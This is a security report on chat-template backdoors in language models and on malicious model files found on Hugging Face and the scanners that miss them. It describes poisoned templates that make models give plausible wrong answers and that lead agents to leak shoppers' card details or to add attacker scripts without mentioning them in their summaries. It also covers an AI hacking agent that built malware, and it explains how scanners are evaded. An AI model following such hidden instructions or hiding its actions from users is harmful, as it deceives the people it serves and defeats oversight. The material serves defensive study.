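Altering one model can show that an attack is possible, but not that it is reliable. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel and colleagues at Pillar and Fujitsu Research of Europe therefore tested 18 open models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights.

The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions, pairing a clean or poisoned template with a prompt that did or did not contain the trigger phrase. When the phrase appeared, the poisoned template instructed the model to give plausible but wrong answers, and average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. The wrong answers were fluent. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son, one model replied that he was to become a doctor, but the correct answer was a priest.

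Using the poisoned template without the phrase, or the phrase without the poisoned template, changed average accuracy by less than two percentage points. However, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B changed by up to six points, so the paper's claim that ordinary use showed no measurable degradation is slightly too strong.

Larger models generally followed the hidden instruction more reliably. Accuracy under attack was 19% for the smallest Llama model and 0.2% for the largest, and the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma families showed the same trend. The main exception was Qwen3-4B, which still answered 68% of the questions correctly. The researchers suggest that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit this way, but say they have not shown cause and effect.

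In a second experiment, the template contained an instruction to include an attacker's web address in answers. The models did so about 90% of the time when the instruction was to show the address openly, 81% when it was to put it in a hidden comment and 67% when it was to encode it. Without the trigger phrase, none of them included it. The researchers also repeated tests on three models with four inference engines, the programs that run the models (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). The average success rate changed by less than five percentage points, as expected, since all four engines use the template to build the prompt before the model processes it.

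These experiments measure whether models obey a system instruction, which their developers want them to do. The useful finding is that so few models resisted an instruction to deceive the user. The experiments provide little evidence about how a model would respond to a more obviously harmful instruction.

### When the model can act

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it can use tools. In one demonstration, researchers gave a web-browsing agent a poisoned model and asked it to use invented card details to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four runs, the agent sent the shopper's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. In three runs on a task that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing.

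Their second demonstration used OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. The agent wrote clean code for a web application until the developer used a routine phrase about preparing it for release. It then did the requested work, but also added a link to an attacker's script and didn't mention the link in its summary. The script ran in the browser of anyone who opened the finished application, so the attack reached people who had never used the model.

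The researchers also ran 3,868 trials on two standard tests of agent security. On AgentDojo, which covers tasks such as banking and email, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger phrase, it succeeded at most 0.8% of the time. According to the paper, most of the failed attacks on Qwen3-8B failed because the model concentrated on the user's task or ran out of room while reasoning, not because it refused.

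On the other test, Agent Security Bench, the attacker wants the agent to choose a malicious tool. With the poisoned template, Mistral-8B did so in 83% of trials and GPT-OSS-20B in about 34%. GPT-OSS-20B also chose the malicious tool in 17% of trials with a clean template, so the poisoned one added about 17 percentage points.

Existing defences against planted instructions helped very little. Most mark emails, web pages and other outside text as untrusted, but a poisoned template's instruction arrives as a system instruction. One defence cut the attack success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task. The paper's abstract counts this as a bypass, though it would be more accurate to say that the defence lowered the rate by making the agent unusable.

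A template is readable text, so the simplest check is to compare it with the one the model's original developer published. This catches any alteration, but also flags the many harmless changes that companies make. The researchers found only 3,130 distinct templates among roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026. A hub could plausibly have people review all of them, and then only new ones.

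*From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, February 2026) left open how many tampered templates were already in circulation. By late November, Düzgün had found some in real use.

### Payload, trigger or backdoor?

The case for calling a poisoned template a backdoor rests on how the model behaves. An older technique, Virtual Prompt Injection, trains a model to behave as if an attacker's sentence had been added to the prompt. A poisoned template actually adds the sentence, and someone who saw only the conversations could not tell which method the attacker had used. *BadTemplate* (2026), by a separate group, also calls its method a backdoor, one that needs no training. Its template puts the attacker's instruction into the system prompt of every conversation, so if the instruction is meant to apply only sometimes, the model has to work out when.

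Calling the attacker's text a payload makes more sense to someone who has to repair the file, since replacing the template with a clean one removes the text. The text is also separate from the template code that delivers it, so the same few lines of code can carry an instruction to give wrong answers or to steal a password.

A template can also be part of a trigger. In the larger campaign that Düzgün found, the template was meant to get the user to run a Windows program already in the file.

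The attacks don't all fit one label, and they need different repairs. Replacing the template with a clean one completely stops the wrong-answer attack, but in the campaign's files it would leave the Windows program in place, where another trigger could still start it.

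## Malicious models found on public hubs

Security companies use "malicious model" for files that attack whoever loads them, harmless demonstrations that researchers uploaded to prove a weakness, and any file that a scanner flags as suspicious. Published totals for Hugging Face range from five to more than 50,000, mostly because the definitions differ.

### What counts as malicious

A working attack harms the user, for example by stealing passwords, mining cryptocurrency or giving a stranger control of the computer. A researcher's test uses the same mechanism harmlessly. In *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, the software security company JFrog describes a test model that opened the calculator on a Mac, which proves the file can start a program but does no damage. Scanners also flag harmless files, because ordinary models sometimes call unusual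 functions.

You often can't tell from the file alone which of these it is. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, a user reported a tiny GGUF file as illegal. The uploader replied that the file demonstrated a missing check in a Python program that reads GGUF files, and that the repository carried a label and a full explanation. The user withdrew the report and admitted to not having read either. A scanner would have been right to flag the file because it could disrupt the program that read it, even though it wasn't uploaded as an attack.

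The largest total includes anything flagged as suspicious. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Protect AI, which scans Hugging Face's models in partnership with the site, had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, or about 1.3%. Four million is more than any count of public repositories this year, so the figure may include deleted models or several versions of the same one.

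JFrog's total of about 100, from February 2024, excludes false alarms and covers only models with what the company called real, harmful payloads, while Protect AI's figure includes anything suspicious. The Next Web's conclusion that the problem had "scaled" therefore doesn't follow from comparing the two. JFrog later built a scanner for Hugging Face to reduce false alarms, and it cut them by 96%, according to Plushcap's *JFrog and Hugging Face Join Forces to Expose Malicious ML Models*, a summary of the company's announcement.

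The smallest total is five models, which Düzgün found in November 2026. All five were working attacks and were still online when Düzgün published. The count covers only GGUF files, so it leaves out malicious pickles and Python files. It also excludes anything Hugging Face had already removed.

Some people also call a model malicious if it will help its user attack others. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safety training had been removed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Such a model may be dangerous to other people without harming the person who downloads it. The two problems overlap, because all five of Düzgün's models were advertised as "uncensored" versions. The original developer often has no part in these versions, so the user also has to trust whoever made the changes (Cornelißen, 2026, *Trojaner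 in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*).

Criminals also abuse model hubs without using models. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware Lures* (2026) reported that 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which are small web applications, advertised fake video game cheats. At least one of the installers contained a program that steals data from Windows computers. In April 2026, Satou's *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (2026) described a malicious JavaScript package whose operator kept stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets.

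According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the July 2026 breach of its servers began with a malicious dataset, not a model, and the company found no sign of tampering with public models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recounts that OpenAI's models carried out the breach while OpenAI was testing them for hacking ability.

### Why downloads are not victims

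Hugging Face shows how often people and programs have downloaded a model, and news reports tend to present that number as a count of victims. Düzgün reports more than 2,400 victims in the headline but explains in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Cornelißen points out the mismatch and adds that nobody knows how many computers the malware infected.

On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer found a repository that copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word but told users to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser passwords, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. The script looked up its instructions on a public website each time it ran, so the attacker could change the malware without editing the repository.

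HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The company considers these numbers almost certainly fake. 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two automatically generated patterns. Users who trust a repository because of its high download count may therefore be relying on a number that the attacker controls. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

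Even a download count that nobody has inflated includes many downloads by machines. Servers often download the same model again each time they start. JFrog scans every new model on the hub several times a day, and if such scans count as downloads, a new repository will have some before any person has looked at it.

A model's download count is usually an upper limit on the number of people affected, and reports commonly treat it as one, as Faisal (2026) does for Düzgün's five models in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. The true number can be higher, because one person may copy a downloaded file to many machines and a second hub may offer the same file with its own counter. Both happen routinely with popular models. The count also doesn't show whether the trigger worked, which depends on the user's software and settings, or on what the user does next.

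### The first finds, in 2024 and 2025

About 95% of the roughly 100 malicious models JFrog found were in PyTorch's format and the rest were in Keras's, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news summary of the findings. Around a fifth opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

JFrog's total of 100 malicious models is hard to interpret. Its article says that these models had real, harmful payloads, but also that most "malicious" payloads on Hugging Face come from researchers and bug hunters with seemingly legitimate purposes. The intent behind its main example is also unclear. A new user had uploaded a PyTorch model that opened a reverse shell on loading, and the address it connected to belonged to a South Korean research network. After that model disappeared, JFrog found the same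 payload in other models, with different addresses. One of those models had a description telling people not to download it.

JFrog's researchers set up an isolated computer with fake passwords and a data scientist's usual tools, and let it connect to the attacker's server. Nobody sent any commands, and the connection dropped after a day. JFrog concluded that the uploaders might be researchers, but criticised them for publishing a working attack that connected to a real address. Several users had reported another model from one of the accounts as dangerous, and JFrog took them to be victims of that model.

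Hugging Face blocked that model after the reports. Its general policy at the time was to label a suspicious pickle "unsafe" but still let anyone download it. JFrog also showed that the labeling had gaps by uploading its own test model, which received no warning.

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two more PyTorch models that had received no warning, and named the technique nullifAI. Both contained the broken pickles described earlier, whose code opened a reverse shell to a fixed address. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like tests of a new method because they didn't imitate any popular model. One had a name similar to those of the 2024 models, which may be a coincidence.

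The two models were less dangerous to ordinary users than the coverage suggested. They used a compression format that PyTorch's standard loading function cannot open, so a victim would have had to unpack the files some other way. The technique mattered more than these two files, because the same broken pickle would have worked in a normal archive.

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. It also changed Picklescan, its pickle scanner, to detect dangerous calls in broken files.

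The clearest pickle attack is the one Rapid7 analysed. Its files downloaded VShell, a program for controlling other people's computers. Security testers used VShell first, criminals adopted it later, and its users include a suspected Chinese state group. The attacker hid the controlling server behind a commercial tunnelling service and kept a copy of VShell in the same Hugging Face repository as the pickles. A researcher demonstrating the technique would not need any of this. Hugging Face's scanners had already flagged the files as suspicious when Rapid7 examined them.

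### Three fake models in 2026

On 30 March 2026, researchers found a repository that supposedly held a version of Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba. Their advisory, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), reports that a real model with the stated settings would have taken up about 300 megabytes. The file was 10 kilobytes and contained no usable weights, only a pickle that opened a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server in Singapore.

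The fake repository had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Hugging Face's scanners had either found no issue or not finished, because the uploader had used an old PyTorch file layout that the scanners did not handle. The researchers told Hugging Face and Amazon, and Hugging Face removed the repository.

The advisory reasonably classifies the model as malicious, because its code would have given a stranger control of the machine. It doesn't identify the stranger. The account had uploaded twelve versions in two days, as somebody testing a method would, and the name of the organisation behind it included the word "testing". The researchers also didn't report whether anyone was receiving the connection. The upload could have been a criminal's rehearsal or a careless researcher's experiment. A current version of PyTorch would probably have refused to load the file under its default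 settings.

Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories uploaded through seven Hugging Face accounts from September 2026, according to the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026). The repositories posed as small Qwen2 models of the kind engineers use to check that a server works. The attacker targeted people who run models on machines with powerful graphics processors, which are also good for mining cryptocurrency.

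If the user had turned on trust_remote_code, the attacker's code started before any model loaded. The most popular fake contained no model. It installed a cryptocurrency miner that was disguised as a Linux system process, restarted itself when someone stopped it, and deleted rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, and a later one tried to break out of the isolated container in which many servers run models.

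Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, deleted the accounts after Pluto complained, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. When Antipov's article came out on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake, but a copy under another account was still available.

The main fake had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto warned that downloads were not a count of infected servers, and its other evidence suggests that far fewer servers were infected. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, or roughly 15 cents per download. The researchers watched nine machines, probably all in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. They may have missed other victims,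 and an open reverse shell could have cost a server's owner much more than the electricity used for mining.

Pluto thinks the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. The code had comments in simplified Chinese, the control servers were in Alibaba's cloud, and the attacker's working hours were consistent with a Chinese speaker. None of this identifies a person, and anyone could have faked the comments.

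The third fake came from an AI agent. On 24 November 2026, a new account published what it described as a tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2. The files were actually a program for stealing passwords and access keys from servers. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine where it was made and sent that machine's secrets to a public Hugging Face repository. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) retells JFrog's investigation of the incident.

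The stolen data showed that the uploader was ARTEX, an AI hacking agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The data included the agent's access key, database password and task list, and showed that the agent was also running a phishing server. JFrog has high confidence in this account but doesn't know who was directing the agent.

The agent had given the fake Llama three ways to run its code: Python files that needed trust_remote_code, two malicious pickles, and a chat template written to escape its restricted engine. PyTorch's current defaults block the pickles and Transformers blocks the template, so for most users only the Python files were dangerous. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second fake with no weights or pickles. Hugging Face showed no warning on it. Its code looked for settings that seem to belong to one company's model-serving system.

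Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Only two were fake models. Nine held malformed files the agent had used to probe how software loads tokenizers, and two were for collecting stolen data. Those last two were empty when JFrog looked, so counting each repository as an attack would give 13, even though no victim is known apart from the agent itself.

### A trojan behind a working model

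The GGUF models that Düzgün found in November 2026 were more patient. They worked as language models, and nothing happened when somebody loaded them.

Düzgün's scan on 26 November covered every public model repository on Hugging Face, nearly 3.3 million. According to Faisal, about 226,000 of these held GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights in total. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) reports that the scan read 572,184 chat templates without running any. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day.

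Two of the five, with 1,946 of the downloads, carried a trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. They came from a new account that created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected companies to release soon, presumably so that the attacker would have the names ready when people started searching for them. The account filled the other two with "uncensored" models on 22 and 24 November. Each had an 11.47-megabyte Windows program after the last of the weights, in a part of the file that GGUF software never reads.

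At that stage the chat templates were clean. On 26 November the attacker replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart. The new template added a hidden instruction in French for the model to begin every answer with a particular command. If a user copied and ran the command, it would extract the program from the model file and start it. The first version looked for the model in only one folder and the second searched more widely, so the attacker seems to have noticed that the first would often fail.

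Because the attack came in two stages, everyone who downloaded the models before 26 November got the trojan without the trigger. That may be most of the 1,946 downloads, which had built up since 22 November. These people still have the program on their disks, but the model will never prompt them to run it. When Faisal's article appeared on 28 November, a new check of all five models had put the total at 2,807. The 379 extra downloads came after the attacker added the trigger, though security researchers and readers of Düzgün's report may have made some of them.

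The attack also worked only if the user ran the command. A model that opens every reply with the same command looks strange, but people who run models at home often ask them for commands and paste the results without much thought, which ThreatRoundup describes as something people do every day. A beginner might also mistake the command for part of the setup.

Once someone ran the command, the program could record keystrokes, the screen and the webcam, steal passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, and target two popular cryptocurrency wallets. Cornelißen adds that it could not read passwords protected by Chrome's newer encryption. When the computer was idle, the program mined the cryptocurrency Monero. It restarted itself every ten minutes and marked itself as essential to Windows, so that ending it would crash the computer. Most of its size was a bundled copy of Tor, a network that conceals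 who is talking to whom, which it used to reach its operator.

The other three models, with 482 downloads in total, were identical copies of one small Qwen3 model. The second account had published them on 21 and 22 November for people interested in security work. They contained the template described earlier but no program. When a user's message included a very common pair of English words, the template added an order for the agent to download and run a script, disguised as a system instruction. The attacker had put the script on a hacked website. Düzgün could not get a copy, so nobody has reported what it did.

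This second attack may have failed often even against agents with the necessary access. In the tests by Fogel and colleagues, smaller models tended to follow hidden instructions less reliably, and Qwen3-4B mostly ignored them. The model in the three repositories has 1.7 billion weights, fewer than half as many as Qwen3-4B. But nobody has published a test of this particular template, and an attack on an agent may need to succeed only once.

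Antivirus programs and pickle scanners flagged none of the live files in Düzgün's tests. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories within about a day of the report, and Cornelißen confirmed on 29 November that they were still disabled. One of the agent-hijacking models was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where it had 173 downloads. Its checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, matched the one Düzgün had published, so it was the same file. Removing a model from one hub doesn't remove it from the others, or from the computers of people who already have it.

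### The cases compared

| Case | Hiding place | Trigger | Goal | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog's main example, 2024 | Pickle | Loading the model | Remote control, possibly as a test | JFrog's routine scans |
| nullifAI, 2025 | Broken pickle | Loading, even though it fails | Remote control, probably as a test | ReversingLabs' scanner |
| Fake Qwen2, March 2026 | Pickle | Loading the model | Remote control | Outside researchers, after three days |
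| Fake OpenAI release, May 2026 | Script beside the model | User runs the script | Stealing passwords and wallets | HiddenLayer, while the model was trending |
| Mining campaign, September–October 2026 | Python files beside the model | Loading with trust_remote_code on | Mining cryptocurrency | Backup files that the attacker left behind |
| AI agent's fakes, November 2026 | Python files; also pickles and a template in the first | Loading with trust_remote_code on, or in outdated or unsafe software | Stealing server passwords and keys | JFrog, helped by the agent's leaked secrets |
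| GGUF trojan, November 2026 | Bytes after the weights | User runs a command that the model prints | Remote control, theft and mining | Düzgün's scan of the whole hub |
| GGUF agent hijack, November 2026 | Chat template, with the script elsewhere | An AI agent obeys the template | Unknown | Düzgün's scan of the whole hub |

People outside Hugging Face found all of these. Hugging Face usually acted within a day or so of a report, but attackers can easily replace a deleted repository. The mining campaign returned within days, and the AI agent put a new fake online in five hours.

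Careless attackers are also more likely to be found. One left backups behind and another stole from itself, and it is hard to say how many careful ones went unnoticed. Düzgün's scan is the best evidence on this point because it didn't depend on attackers' mistakes. It covered every template on the hub and found two accounts misusing them. This suggests poisoned templates were still very rare in late November 2026, at least those crude enough for the scan to recognise.

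None of these attackers hid anything in the values of the weights. They had little reason to, since a few lines of Python or some bytes at the end of a file worked and got past the scanners. This is only limited evidence that attackers avoid this method, because the scans that found these cases searched for code, suspicious text and extra bytes. They would have missed a payload spread through the weights, though the separate decoder it needs might have revealed it.

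## Scanning model files for malicious code

Hugging Face scans every uploaded file, but people outside the company found all of the attacks described above, and its scanners missed several of them completely.

A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions in order, much as Python's loader would, but doesn't run them. It records the name of each function the instructions would fetch, then compares the names with a list to label the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the site reads pickles with a module included in Python for taking them apart. This method makes sense because a pickle can only name functions already on the user's machine, so an attack has to name one capable of doing harm. But a name alone doesn't show what arguments the function would receive or what would happen to its result.

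### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

ModelScan, an open-source tool from the security company Protect AI, flags any file that uses an operation on its list of forbidden ones, so it misses dangerous operations its developers haven't thought of. Python has few functions designed to run commands, but many ordinary functions end up calling one of them. *The Art of Hide and Seek* counted 133 functions an attacker could use, drawn from Python's standard library and three packages that AI software commonly installs.

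Fickling flags every operation outside a short list of permitted ones, but nearly every real model needs something that isn't on the list. When Qin and colleagues ran it on several hundred harmless models, it flagged 99.6% of those it could read, so its warnings do little to distinguish malicious files from harmless ones.

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both a list of dangerous names and a list of safe ones, and it marks anything on neither list as suspicious for the user to look into. In the same test, it wrongly flagged 177 of 697 harmless models, about 25%. ModelScan wrongly flagged only about 4%, but it could read only 70% of the files and returned no result for the rest.

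Longer lists of forbidden functions wouldn't fix every problem, because some functions have both legitimate and malicious uses. For example, a common Python function that fetches part of an object by name can be used in an attack, but it is also needed to rebuild models in the YOLO family, which detect objects in images. ModelScan forbids this function, which accounts for all 16 of its false alarms in a comparison in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026).

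Ali and Case tested four scanners on 252 harmless models and on 41 malicious ones that they had found on Hugging Face in spring 2026:

| Scanner | What it flags | Malicious models caught (of 41) | Harmless models wrongly flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden operations | 12 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Forbidden and unfamiliar operations | 23 | 16 |
| Fickling | Anything not permitted | 33 | 252 |
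| ModelAudit | Forbidden operations and signs of known flaws | 38 | 91 |

The scanners that catch more also tend to raise more false alarms. The table slightly overstates how well all four perform, because the 41 models are those that Ali and Case's own tool detected, and any model that tool missed is left out. ModelAudit missed three models because it hung on those files.

### What Hugging Face shows its users

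According to its *Malware Scanning*, Hugging Face scans a repository's files each time someone changes the repository. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) lists five scanners whose results the site displayed this year.

Hugging Face scans files with its own tool, PickleScan. The site lists the functions that a pickle would fetch beside the file and highlights any that look suspicious. It also uses ClamAV, a free antivirus program from Cisco. For years ClamAV looked only for ordinary malware, but in 2025 Cisco added checks for dangerous pickles and agreed to scan every public file on the site. Hugging Face added VirusTotal, a service that passes a file to dozens of antivirus programs, in October 2025. VirusTotal (2025) said it was also adding PickleScan, ModelScan and other specialised tools to its own service.

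The remaining two, Protect AI's Guardian and JFrog's scanner, have nearly opposite policies. Guardian treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the code's purpose, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. JFrog's scanner extracts the code and analyses what it would do, because code inside model files "is not always malicious", according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*.

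When the scanners disagree, the site shows the most severe label. In a 2025 test by Digregorio and colleagues, only Guardian detected one of the Keras attacks, and that was enough for the site to label the file unsafe. But the rule also accumulates the scanners' false alarms. Guardian also warned about harmless Keras models that contained a Lambda layer, and another scanner on the site gave such models the stronger label "unsafe".

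Qin and colleagues have the best evidence on how Hugging Face uses these labels in practice. Their sample of popular new repositories contained 8,859 pickle files with a scan result. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", so about a third carried a warning. The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found that all were harmless. Most were YOLO models that used the dual-purpose function.

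This doesn't mean that "unsafe" labels are always wrong, because the sample included only repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and few malicious models last long enough to become that popular. But people who stick to popular models, as most are told to, will probably never see a correct warning.

A careful user could in principle investigate each warning, but hardly anyone will do that much work for a download. Kellas and colleagues investigated one popular text-analysis model, with over a million downloads, that the site had marked as needing attention. They had to review the model's operations and then read the source code of the library that made it before concluding that it was harmless.

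A file may also have no label, which can mean that its scan is pending, still running or has failed, according to Hugging Face's documentation. Qin and colleagues found 685 pickles without a valid result, about 7% of those in their sample. They checked these by hand too and found nothing malicious, but a user can't tell an unscanned file from one whose scan found nothing. Hugging Face calls its pickle scan "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final check to the user.

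### Counting false alarms

The figure of four million scanned models, which news reports were still repeating in 2026, counts versions of models. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that its scanner, Guardian, had scanned 4.47 million versions in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025. If each of the 51,700 models with a reported problem is a separate repository, Guardian flagged about 3.7% of the repositories it scanned. Given Guardian's policy, the 51,700 figure is closer to a count of models able to run code than a count of attacks.

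Because very few models are malicious, even a good scanner's alarms are mostly false. Düzgün scanned about 3.27 million repositories and confirmed five malicious GGUF models. A scanner that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of harmless repositories, which is far better than any scanner in the table, would raise about 3,270 false alarms on the same set. If it also caught all five malicious models, about one alarm in 655 would be real. A person who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need about 545 hours, or more than three months of full-time work. For even half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless repository in 650,000.

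Düzgün's five are only the GGUF cases, and the numbers improve a lot where attacks are more common. Ali and Case found their 41 malicious models among 105,000 that people had uploaded to Hugging Face in about six weeks. A scanner with the same 0.1% error rate would raise 105 false alarms there, so if it caught all 41, more than a quarter of its alarms would be right. (Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was the fake Qwen2 model from March. Many of the others may have been somebody's tests.)

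Actual scanners have false-positive rates much higher than 0.1%. Ali and Case ran their four scanners on 10,000 models, and together the scanners flagged 565. The researchers checked each flagged model and confirmed eight as malicious, or about 70 false alarms for every malicious model found.

A company that scans models can tolerate a first pass that raises many false alarms, as long as it has analysts or better software to sort through them. A person downloading a single model sees only the warning, with no indication of how often such warnings are wrong.

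### What scanners miss

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao et al., 2024) describes the first systematic study of malicious code on model hubs. Its system, MalHug, extracted suspicious code from model files and from the scripts that load datasets, traced how data moved through it, and looked for known attack patterns. It found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700, and nine malicious scripts among 176,000 datasets.

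Later researchers have used the malicious models that MalHug found to test other scanners. Pradhan and colleagues report that PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84 out of 85, although they also write that they used 64 of the models. Most of these attacks used the same well-known Python function, which is on most scanners' blocklists. Simple scanners therefore did well against the attacks uploaded by 2024.

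Scanners for malicious model files did badly when researchers tried to evade them. *The Art of Hide and Seek* tested PickleScan, ModelScan and two scanners used on Hugging Face's site, Hugging Face's own and Guardian. The researchers first examined five AI libraries and found 22 routes by which loading a model can lead to reading a pickle, many of them involving a pickle packed inside another kind of file. They tested each route with an obvious attack that every scanner recognises in an ordinary pickle. All four scanners missed it on 19 routes. Guardian did best and handled the other three, though not all of them fully.

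The researchers also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error before it returned a result, and seven of them worked against all four scanners. When they tested the 133 risky functions mentioned earlier, nearly all got past three of the scanners, and 89% got past Guardian.

The 133 functions show that the lists are incomplete, which their maintainers can fix by adding names. The 22 routes are more troubling because the scanners had the right name on their lists but never found the pickle, since they opened the file differently from the loading software. The broken nullifAI pickles from 2025 worked for a similar reason. As a ReversingLabs researcher explained in CyberScoop's *hugging face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, PickleScan checked that a pickle was valid before scanning it, while Python's loader runs a pickle without first checking that it is valid.

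Applegate and Kellas found that some of these mismatches come from Python itself. Two of Python's three pickle readers load files, and the third, which PickleScan and ModelScan rely on, only takes them apart for inspection. The researchers wrote a program, PickleFuzzer, that generates random valid pickles, gives each one to all three readers, and compares the errors and the contents of memory at the end. It found 14 previously unreported disagreements. An attacker could use four of them to get a malicious file past scanners like Hugging Face's. The researchers reported all 14 to Python's developers, who had released six fixes by the time the paper came out. PickleFuzzer doesn't test malformed files, and it can't show that no other disagreements exist.

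The largest test is *ShadowPickle* (July 2026), in which Pradhan and colleagues made three malicious versions of each of 1,000 popular harmless models, using a different method for each version. They ran the resulting 3,000 models through five tools: PickleScan, ModelScan, Fickling, ModelTracer (which loads each model and monitors what it does), and PyTorch's restricted loader. The tools missed the attack in 7,280 of 15,000 tests (48.5%), and in 63% of the tests that used the method hardest to detect.

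I would not read much into the 48.5%, since it depends almost entirely on which tools the researchers chose.

PickleScan and ModelScan each missed all 3,000 malicious models. Fickling missed none but flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models. ModelTracer missed 319 attacks and raised no false alarms. The restricted loader missed 961, all of them built with the hardest method.

Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded examples to Hugging Face. The hardest method got past all five of the site's scanners. For the other two, only Hugging Face's PickleScan raised a warning, because the files used names that weren't on its safe list. It marked them as suspicious, not malicious. Such a warning probably wouldn't stand out, since about a third of the pickles in Qin and colleagues' sample carry a "caution" label.

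The hardest method succeeds because a list contains only names, and a scanner that reads a model file can't check what code a name stands for on the user's computer. But all three methods are less dangerous than a pickle that works by itself, because they need the user to install or download something besides the model.

### Repairs

The quickest way to fix a scanner is to add the names and file layouts it misses. Protect AI updated Guardian after some of the reports from *The Art of Hide and Seek*, but more than 40 other reports were still waiting for review when the paper came out. Ali and Case later tested the 2026 versions of four scanners against ten of the published loading-route attacks. ModelAudit caught five, PickleScan and Fickling caught three each, and ModelScan caught two.

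Developers of loading software can also close a route themselves, but they don't always do so. Keras's team fixed the one the researchers reported. The team behind TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models on servers, replied that its route was an intended feature. Nvidia fixed one route in its NeMo toolkit and postponed fixing the other for a year, saying it could not do so "without rendering the application unusable".

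Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, addresses the mismatch by letting the real loading software open the file and find the pickle. DITTO intercepts the pickle before it runs and works through its instructions without executing the risky ones. It then gives the few steps that matter to a language model, which judges whether they look like an attack or like the rebuilding of a model. On a test set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO missed no attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless models. At that rate, it would raise about 67 false alarms on the 9,544 pickles in the researchers' survey of popular new repositories, compared with roughly 2,400 for PickleScan. The researchers assembled the test set themselves and had designed DITTO to catch some of its attacks, so an attacker who knows how DITTO works might get past it.

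Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, instead runs the model in an isolated process and records the system calls it makes. It compares these with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as reading a private key and then sending data of about the same size over the network. Disguising the file helps an attacker much less against this method, because the attack must still perform harmful actions. ModelShield caught all 29 published evasions the researchers tried and raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models.

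It did miss 37 of the 84 malicious models in the same test set. Of these, 23 did nothing harmful when they ran, and 16 of those only printed a message. But a scanner that runs models can only detect what they do on its own machine. Nine models were missed because the test computer lacked a package they needed or wasn't running Windows, and a victim's computer might well have both.

Running models is also slower than reading them. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model. At that speed, one machine would need about 15 months to scan 3.27 million repositories, though a company the size of Hugging Face could spread the work over many machines.

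### Is scanning worth having?

Scanning is useful because most malicious models so far have been crude, and even simple scanners caught nearly all of MalHug's. Hugging Face scans files for everyone, including people who don't know about pickle. Evading these scans takes effort, and published tricks become less useful as scanners catch up. Pradhan and colleagues tried five models built with one older trick, and four of their five tools now catch all of them. Scans also help the people who remove malware. JFrog, ReversingLabs and Düzgün all found malicious models by scanning.

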